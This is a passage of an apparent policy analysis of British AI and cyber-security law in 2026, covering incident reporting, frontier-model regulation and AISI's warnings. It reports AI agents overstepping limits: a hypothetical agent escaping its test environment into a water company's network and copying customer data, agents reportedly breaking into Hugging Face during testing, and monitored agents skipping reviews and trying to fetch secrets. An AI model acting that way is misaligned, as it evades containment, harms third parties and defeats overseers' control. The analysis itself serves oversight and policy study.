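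Smith complains that ministers added such a wide power at the last stage for substantive amendments, leaving little time for scrutiny. MPs did debate the Bill again after the Lords added the clause, and the Bill was still not law at the start of December. The government has promised to consult industry on the details.

Other proposals went further in widening who the Bill covers. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment from Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, that would extend the Bill to a data centre of any size if Ofcom thought an incident there would seriously affect the economy or daily life.

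### One break-in, reported twice

Suppose an American developer is testing an agent. One Friday night the agent gets out of the test environment and into the network of a British water company, which is not one of the developer's customers. It copies a file containing the names, addresses and phone numbers of 4,000 of the water company's customers. It also reaches the system that controls the pumps but changes nothing, and the water supply is not interrupted. The water company notices the break-in on Monday morning. The developer finds out five weeks after the break-in, when someone there reads the record of the test.

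The water company has to report first. Under current rules, it must tell the ICO by Thursday, because the stranger who has its customers' details could use them for fraud. It probably doesn't have to tell the water industry's regulator, because the water supply wasn't affected. The ICO will hear about an unknown intruder and a lost file, and will have no reason to suspect an AI agent.

Under the Bill, an intruder inside the pump controls would probably be reportable, since it could have cut off the water supply. The regulator and the NCSC would get a first notice by Tuesday morning. This is an improvement because the NCSC could warn other water companies the same day, though it still wouldn't know the cause. If the company's defences had stopped the agent on Friday, the event would have been a near miss, which Miller says firms would report voluntarily, if at all.

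The developer runs no essential service in Britain, so the NIS Regulations don't apply to it. The duty to report a data breach falls on the organisation that controls the data, and the breach happened in the water company's systems. Lawyers might argue that the developer became responsible for the copied file by holding it. That would oblige the developer to handle the file lawfully, but probably not to report the break-in.

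The Bill as introduced wouldn't change this. Smith thinks a developer could come within the Bill's scope as a critical supplier, such as when an energy company uses its model. But the developer in the example doesn't supply the water company with anything. Ministers might be able to use the new clause to question the developer afterwards, if they had worked out which one it was.

| Rule | Water company | Developer |
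|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | Tell the ICO by Thursday | Probably no duty to report the break-in |
| NIS Regulations 2018 | Probably nothing, because the water kept running | Nothing |
| Bill as introduced | First notice by Tuesday, full notice by Thursday | Nothing, unless a regulator has designated it as a critical supplier |
| The October clause | The government can gather information | It might have to answer questions |

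If Parliament also gave the developer 24 hours to report, its notice would arrive about five weeks after the water company's. That would be too late to help with the first response, but the notice would identify the cause and could show which other organisations the agent had tried to break into. If the agent had tried 40 organisations and got into one, only the developer would have a record of all 40, because each of the other 39 would have seen a single failed attempt among thousands of others that week.

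A reporting deadline would not have shortened the five weeks in which nobody read the record. Swaelens makes this point about mandatory reporting in general, and wants a duty to monitor agents while they are running. His company works in AI security, so he has a commercial interest in such a duty, but the Australian case supports him.

### The NCSC's forecasts and its November count

The NCSC also hears about attacks in which criminals or hostile states use AI deliberately. In *State of the Cyber Nation*, published on 3 November 2026, it judged AI-powered malware "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to IBTimes UK. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80–90%. The National Risk Register puts the probability of an attack on police systems at 5–25%. The two figures are compatible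 because the register scores one severe scenario against one target, while the NCSC's forecast would come true if AI-powered malware played a part in any ransomware attack on any part of the critical infrastructure.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, also warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents within months, according to ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*. On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a panel of MPs who chair other committees, that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*).

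Burnham gave no totals, so the ratio is hard to interpret. His statement would fit a rise from 30 reports in six months to 31 in one month, or from 3,000 to 3,100 over the same periods. The count also depends on victims recognising AI and choosing to tell the NCSC. The NCSC's guidance on "agentic offensive frameworks", which let an AI model run ordinary hacking tools and adjust to the results, probably taught some victims what to look for. Attacks could therefore have risen less than sixfold. It would still be surprising if they hadn't risen at all, since the NCSC had described a marked increase since September, and several organisations had suffered downtime or compromised systems.

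### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, detected an intrusion on the night of Thursday 26 November. On Saturday it confirmed a deliberate attack, "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems", according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The DWP had taken a range of online services down as a precaution, and several were still offline that day, but it paid pensions and benefits as normal.

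The role of AI is less certain. Burnham first told the Liaison Committee that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated an attack that used AI tools, but later in the same answer he said the government was "confirming" that it had. Downing Street made only the first, weaker claim. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, points out that Burnham didn't say whether human hackers had used AI or an AI agent had carried out the attack itself. Speed is weak evidence on its own, because criminals have automated their attacks for decades. The government may well have better evidence that it hasn't published.

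The authorities had not established who was responsible (Associated Press (2026)) or finished checking for stolen data. The DWP had found no evidence that anyone took personal information, but that does not show that nobody did. Downing Street said on the Friday, less than a day after the DWP noticed the attack, that no other department appeared to be a target.

Burnham ordered an expert-led review at the DWP and a rapid check of defences across government. Narayan had already described two pilots in which officials used frontier AI to look for weaknesses before attackers found them. The officials found and addressed 1,352 weaknesses in 548 collections of code across 18 departments, which he did not name. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a central monitoring service had cut the time departments take to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight, though the NCSC now advises fixing weaknesses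 within hours.

The Bill's reporting duties would not have applied to this attack, because they cover operators of essential services and their suppliers but not central government departments. The DWP told the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre anyway, and data protection law covers its records. But the Bill would give a water company a legal deadline for telling its regulator about an intruder, and the DWP would have no such deadline. Ministers could set an equivalent one for departments by instruction, without waiting for Parliament.

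### Should developers have to report?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's Nuala Polo objected on 12 October that incident reporting was still only being considered and might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services. The clause tabled a week later partly addresses her complaint that ministers had proposed no new power, but developers still have no duty to volunteer what they know. The water company's case suggests she is right about this gap, because the victim can describe the damage but often only the developer can explain it.

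Burnham seems to agree with her in principle. One of his four aims for Britain's G20 presidency is for developers to "swiftly report incidents" to governments and the public. He hopes to have an agreement, the "Manchester Compact", ready to sign in November 2027. He was therefore asking other countries to accept a duty that his own Bill didn't contain. In his defence, most of the developers are American, and a promise signed by the United States would bind them better than a British rule. However, President Trump has rejected international guardrails for AI, so the United States may not sign.

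The best argument against requiring developers to report incidents is that it could discourage them from looking. A company that must report every break-in by its agents, and may be fined or sued as a result, has a reason not to look very hard. OpenAI and Anthropic published their cases although no British law required it, and a badly designed rule could make the next disclosure shorter and more guarded. In aviation, airlines must report events that could have endangered an aircraft, even if nobody was hurt, but the law limits the use of those reports to punish honest mistakes. A rule on AI could give the same protection to developers that report promptly and reserve penalties for those that hide incidents or don't monitor their agents.

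Security companies mostly worry about scope. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks welcomed the attention to incident reporting but warned against "heavy-handed regulation" that would harm competitiveness. Swaelens said success would depend on which organisations have to report, what counts as "frontier" and what counts as an incident. If "frontier" covered only the most capable models, the rules would miss many of the attacks the NCSC has been seeing, which used familiar weaknesses and gave attackers no new abilities.

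Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells software that controls access to computer systems, wants the Bill to consider kill switches for agents. A switch would help only after somebody noticed the problem, which took months in the Australian case.

Smith worries about access to AI models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Heavier British rules might raise the UK figure towards the EU's. A reporting duty seems unlikely to raise it much, since it would apply after an incident and would place little burden on a careful developer. The wider powers she describes, to inspect AI companies and require them to test their models, would give developers a stronger reason to delay releases.

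Near misses can be ordinary events. When Miller's firm, HelmGuard, began monitoring its own agents, it found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and, once, tried to fetch secrets from its live systems. Its defences stopped that attempt. Each action was buried 50 to 100 steps into a task. Requiring a report of every such action would swamp the government with trivial cases. A workable rule might cover only attempts to get into another organisation's systems, or to get around a control meant to stop the agent.

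### A national incident database

In its 2024 paper *AI incident reporting*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience noted that news outlets had reported more than 10,000 AI incidents since 2014, and argued that the government had no central, up-to-date picture of them. It recommended that the government start by reporting incidents in its own use of AI, and suggested a pilot database inside DSIT. The October announcements did not include a database.

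Reports about AI still go to different bodies. The ICO receives reports of data breaches, sector regulators of disruptions to essential services, and the NCSC of cyber attacks, while developers can choose what to tell AISI. There is no public sign that CAIRF receives these reports, although they could supply some of the base rates missing from its risk register.

A useful database would need to record the same few details for each case, such as the model and version, whether a person had directed it, how long detection took and whether harm followed. Officials could then better judge whether a rise in counts like November's came from more attacks or better reporting. The NCSC is one candidate to run the database, since it would get the Bill's 24-hour notices and is used to handling secrets, but its security work doesn't cover ordinary mistakes by AI tools.

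Foreign cases would belong in the database too, because the same models run in Britain. According to Telecompaper, the Bill would limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Australia. A British regulator could therefore exchange reports with the United States, where it could learn more about the developers, and with Australia, whose government waited months to hear about the incident involving its own portal.

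## Proposals for a frontier AI law

No British law lets a regulator stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. In February 2024 the Conservative government set out the conditions under which it would legislate. Labour promised binding rules and won the next election. At the start of December 2026 there was still no government bill, although two parliamentary committees had called for one that autumn.

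### The Conservative conditions of February 2024

On 6 February 2024, Rishi Sunak's government published its response to the consultation on the 2023 white paper. It kept the policy of regulating AI through existing regulators, but accepted that the policy might fail for "highly capable general-purpose AI", its term for foundation models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. Existing law mostly applies to deployers, which may be unable to find a dangerous ability in a model, let alone remove it. Some regulators could act against a developer within their own fields. But no single regulator's remit covers a model with thousands of uses, so there could be serious risks that no regulator is responsible for.

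Ministers considered two measures for deciding which models a law aimed at a few developers should cover. One was *compute*, the number of calculations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this before training starts, and an inspector can check it easily. The EU's AI Act uses it, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The other was capability, meaning what a model can do in risky areas such as cyber attacks. Capability is closer to the danger, but nobody can measure it until the model exists.

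A compute threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every year, then after three years a developer could reach the same ability with an eighth as much, 1.25 × 10²⁵, and the law would not apply. Lowering the threshold each year would fix this, but would bring in more companies each time, including small ones. A law based on capability has to require new tests when a model changes, because AISI found that two versions of Claude Mythos Preview with the same name performed differently about a month apart. The government leaned towards combining compute and capability in thresholds that it could change.

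The government also set conditions for legislating. Existing safeguards would have to be inadequate, and current legal powers unable to deal with the risk. Ministers would have to doubt that every relevant developer would keep its voluntary commitments, and they would need a targeted remedy that did not unduly hold back innovation and competition. These conditions are sensible, but the government didn't say how it would judge whether any of them had been met, so a minister who didn't want a bill could always say that it was too early.

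According to Wired-GOV's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the Commons science committee said in May 2024, shortly before the election, that the sectoral approach was right and that the next government should be ready to legislate if regulators and voluntary commitments fell short.

### Labour's missing bill

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the aim more vaguely and did not include an AI bill. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a law the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding.

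The Guardian reported in June 2025 that Labour had first planned a short bill that would have made companies hand over large models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, for AISI to test. Ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, and now wanted a broader bill in the next session of Parliament that would also deal with copyright. That session began in 2026 without such a bill. Ministers never published a draft, so it is unclear how the testing duty would have worked. It might have covered only models on general sale, for example, which would have excluded Mythos 5.1.

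*AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article on the Labour-supporting site LabourList, blamed the delay on "competing priorities". In a June 2026 debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer asked the government to give the white paper's five principles legal force and to have businesses appoint AI responsible officers. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had proposed such officers in a private member's bill that passed the Lords in 2024 but fell when Parliament dissolved for the election.

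After the agent break-ins of summer 2026, members of both Houses proposed more drastic measures. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed adding an emergency "kill switch" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let the state order the shutdown of a malfunctioning model. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere.

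Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill to ban *superintelligence*, which usually means AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the issue, drafted it. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously harm British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)). This definition avoids the question of what intelligence is, but it may cover more than its drafters intended. A hacking model that could take police systems offline might qualify, even if it could do nothing else. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that developers would need to build such a system.

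The bill's second reading was due on 13 November. According to *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon*, an article on Mondaq, it was unlikely to go much further without government support, because private members' bills rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers had backed a ban, so the bill is better evidence of opinion in Parliament than of what a law will contain.

### A human rights committee asks for an AI Act

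Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which spent 14 months on a broader inquiry, taking more than 70 written submissions and holding ten evidence sessions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), covers sexual deepfakes and AI that profiles prisoners, flags workers for discipline without good cause or scans faces in public.

The committee's main complaint is that developers can too easily pass liability to deployers, who are often smaller and less able to prevent harm. It wants everyone in the supply chain to carry out *due diligence*, meaning checks for unacceptable risks to human rights, with heavier duties for companies that have more control and for systems that pose more danger. If a council bought a tool for spotting benefit fraud, the council would check how its staff use the results, the software firm would check the tool for bias,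 and the model's developer would check the model. At present, the council would probably be the first to face a legal claim.

Some uses of AI would be illegal. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* gives subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of biometric data as examples, and Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, adds software that infers people's emotions. Other high-risk activities would need prior approval. A single independent body would write codes of practice, monitor harms and impose sanctions. According to the lawyers Ludlam and colleagues, it could also test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. The government's reply was due by 14 November.

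This design works better for tools with a known use than for foundation models. A regulator can approve a face-scanning system for a football ground, but it can't approve in advance everything people will do with a language model. For frontier models, the problem is whether they should be on sale at all, a question the Commons business committee took up two months later.

### Ten gaps and ten remedies

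The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind responded the same day (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). AISI and senior officials appeared last. The MPs agreed their report, *Guardrails for growth*, four weeks later and published it on 18 November. It is the first in a planned series, and several of its remedies are still outlines because it was produced quickly.

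The table compares the ten gaps the committee identified with the law at the start of December 2026. The remedies come from the report and the summary by the Society for Computers & Law (SCL).

| Gap | Law as it stands | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds | None for frontier models; developers write their own | Ministers set the limits and answer to Parliament for them |
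| No statutory powers for model access | AISI depends on agreements; Ofcom and the ICO can demand information only for their own duties | Developers of designated high-risk systems must give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent check of safety claims | None for models; Approved Bodies check higher-risk medical devices | A regulator can require independent verification |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | No specific rules; the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers people who knowingly gain unauthorised access | A regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
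| No safety evidence before release | Services under the Online Safety Act must assess the risk of illegal content | Independently scrutinised safety assessments before deployment |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Some victims must report; developers have no general duty | Compulsory reports of incidents and near misses |
| No power to stop unsafe development or deployment | Sector regulators can restrict products and firms in their own fields | A regulator can delay, forbid or suspend |
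| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | No special rule for open-weight models | Stronger safeguards before a developer publishes a model it can't recall |
| Poor liability and redress | Contract, consumer, negligence and data protection law, with unclear shares of blame | Clear responsibility along the supply chain and routes to compensation |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Employment law protects some disclosures by workers in Britain | Protected channels for reporting concerns about AI |

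An incident in summer 2026 exposed the gap in controls on testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered the break-in. The Computer Misuse Act was written for human hackers. To convict someone of unauthorised access, a prosecutor has to prove that the person meant to get in and knew they had no permission, and OpenAI's staff had not told the agents to attack.

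The committee wants ministers to bring an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. It does not think one law can do everything, and its report combines targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. The general duty is probably the most useful of these for a technology that changes quickly. British employers have a similar duty under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 to protect people as far as is reasonably practicable. The Act covers machines invented since 1974 because it doesn't list specific machines.

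### A regulator with the power to stop a release

Suppose a developer tells AISI that it will release a new model in a month, and AISI finds that the model takes over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. Today AISI can report this to the developer, the NCSC and ministers, and the developer decides what to do.

Under the committee's plan, ministers would already have used AISI's evidence to decide how much risk is acceptable. A new regulator would compare the result with that limit. It could demand an independent check of the developer's safeguards, delay the release or forbid it. If the developer later made a material change to the model's abilities, safeguards or use, the regulator would reassess the model, and it could suspend the service if nobody could control the risk.

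The hardest part is setting a limit that a court would uphold. Suppose ministers choose a 25% success rate, and the regulator bans any model that succeeds at least three times in ten attempts. A model with a true rate of 10% would still be banned about 7% of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% would pass about 5% of the time. A model at exactly 25% would have a 47% chance of being banned. A developer that lost months of sales would challenge the result, so the law or a code would have to fix the number of attempts, the computing budget and whether safeguards are switched on during testing. A single score would also be a poor basis for a ban, so the regulator would need to consider the model's safeguards and likely users.

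The committee wants the regulator to be separate from AISI so that AISI can keep the cooperation of developers and hire the scarce specialists it needs. The separation also clarifies responsibilities. Scientists report what a model can do, elected ministers decide how much danger the public should accept, and the regulator enforces the decision. If AISI did all three jobs, it would have to defend its own bans, and critics could suspect that it had designed the tests to justify them.

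The LabourList contributor preferred to make AISI the regulator, because it already has the expertise. This is a serious argument, because a new body would compete with AISI for the same few people and would probably have to ask AISI to run the tests for its first years. Developers would then still worry about what they showed the institute. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI's path as delicate as calls for regulation grow, and a separate regulator would make it only somewhat less so. Separation still seems the better choice, because the institute could still do research with companies on subjects where enforcement is unlikely.

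### AISI's letter to the prime minister

AISI had usually described its work as evidence for others to act on. On 29 November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a broader warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which they published the next day at his request.

They told him that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence that this was accelerating. The extreme case is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they thought this prospect had come "a lot closer in recent months" but said it was highly uncertain how far the trend would go. They said they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities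 could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" that they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

In the passages that Burnham and the press quoted, the directors gave no probability or date. They said there is no reliable evidence that safety techniques will work, which is easier to defend than a forecast that they will fail. Burnham was less cautious when he told MPs that the world was at a "tipping point". But a government can legislate without being sure of a disaster. If the state's own testers can't show that the safeguards will hold, that is a reason to require developers to show it, which is roughly what the committee's safety assessments would do.

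### Burnham's principles and the Manchester Compact

Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee on 30 November and set out four principles that he wants other countries to accept:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
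- AI is a force for good, in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree them as the "Manchester Compact" at the summit he will host on 27–28 November 2027. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. It does not appear to have done so by the first days of that month, so it was still unclear whether the standards would cover only how to test a model or also what result should stop a release. Including the latter would make the standards far more useful but also much harder to agree.

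Burnham's new AI Cabinet Committee should make it easier to settle disputes between departments. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. But the announcements of 30 November did not include a frontier AI bill. In response to the attack on the DWP, 10 Downing Street promised an amendment to the cyber bill that would commit ministers to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services. It also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and to a National Cyber Action Plan due on 9 December. Most of these measures would help Britain withstand attacks, but none would let a regulator stop the release of an AI model.

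Commentators disagreed about how much influence Burnham has. In a round-up by The Week, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Robert Booth of The Guardian thought Burnham could soon shape the world's response. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought Burnham's slowness to worry reflected poorly on him. Ough also thought Britain could gain leverage by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres. That might make the country less dependent on American developers, but it would also spread models that nobody can recall once they are released.

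### What a British ban could reach

The government's objection to the kill switch applies to most of the committee's plan, because most frontier developers are foreign. How strong the objection is depends on the harm. A power to stop releases would protect British users much better than British networks. If a gang abroad used an American model to attack British police systems, a ban on selling the model in Britain would do almost nothing, since the gang could still use it from another country. If the same model gave patients dangerous advice through a hospital's software, a British ban would stop this, although the hospital would need another way to do the work.

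A UK law could also regulate some AI development, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a British regulator could inspect and pause work there. Google could respond by moving the work to California, and MPs would have to judge how likely that is.

Conflict with the United States would hinder some powers more than others. The Associated Press notes that the Trump administration has made winning the AI race against China a priority, and in September it reportedly asked companies to hold models back from British testers. A British order to hand over a model could therefore force a company to defy one of the two governments, but an order not to sell it in Britain would not, because no American rule requires companies to sell there. A regulator could use this by making testing a condition of access to the British market. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, made a similar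 suggestion to ITPro, that transparency be "a condition of operating here". A company could still obey both governments by staying out of Britain, which would leave British customers without its models.

Developers have themselves asked for binding rules. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that OpenAI called in September for mandatory national regulation, with independent assessments and rules on when development should slow or stop, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for AI legislation in November. They may have an American law in mind rather than a British one. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that rich companies can more easily afford expensive tests, so strict rules could protect the leading developers from competitors. Still, a company that has asked for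 independent assessment will find it awkward to refuse one in Britain on principle.

### Growth, and rules that go out of date

The committee argues that safeguards would help growth because people and firms adopt technology they trust. It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, assuming AI adds 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. At the bottom of the range, 0.4 points, the gain would be nearer £120 billion. Neither figure measures the effect of a safety law. The claim about trust is plausible, but it could be wrong, since millions of people already use chatbots without such a law.

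The burden depends mostly on how many companies the law covers. Ludlam and colleagues report fears in the technology sector that excessive regulation would stifle innovation, and note that developers never finish a model in the way a manufacturer finishes a product. The human rights committee's Act would reach many British firms that build or use AI, whereas a frontier law would directly affect perhaps a dozen developers, few of them British. The main burden on British firms would be delays, if a developer launched its newest model in Britain some months after America. Such delays could matter a great deal to a software firm that competes with American rivals.

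Ministers also doubt that fixed rules can keep up with AI. A government witness told a parliamentary committee that "static forms of regulation" may not suit where AI is likely to go. Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, and nearly 13 months later it was not yet law. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it would have grown more than sixfold in that time. A capability threshold written into a bill could therefore be useless before the bill passed.

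The usual solution is to put the duties and powers in an Act and leave the thresholds to regulations or codes that ministers or the regulator can change quickly. Parliament then has less say over the thresholds, which determine who the law applies to. Critics made the same complaint about the power to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots. A reasonable compromise would be for Parliament to vote on the thresholds regularly, perhaps once a year.

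### The 2024 conditions at the end of 2026

By late 2026 there was a much stronger case that the conditions set in February 2024 had been met. AISI had told the prime minister that it lacked reliable evidence that safety techniques would hold. Developers still set their own thresholds for danger, so two companies could get the same test result and only one might delay its model. The reported American request also showed that voluntary cooperation can fail even when a company is willing, because its own government may object.

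A law would solve only part of this. It could replace private thresholds with public ones for any model sold in Britain, and let the regulator cite a formal refusal when a company withheld access. It could not make the United States share a model, which is the best reason to pursue the G20 compact as well. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, asked in a September letter for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. But the G20 compact could be weak, or the United States might not sign it, and the business committee warned ministers not to let negotiations delay safeguards at home.

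Ministers can still fairly disagree with the MPs about the one remaining condition, that the remedy be targeted and do little harm to innovation. The committee has described a regulator and its powers but has not said in detail which models it would cover. The government would have to choose between defining them by compute and by capability, as it did in 2024.

The timetable is slow in either case. The committee asked ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, by mid-February 2027. If ministers introduced a bill in the next session and it took as long as the cyber bill, it would probably not become law until 2028, and the regulator would still have to hire staff.
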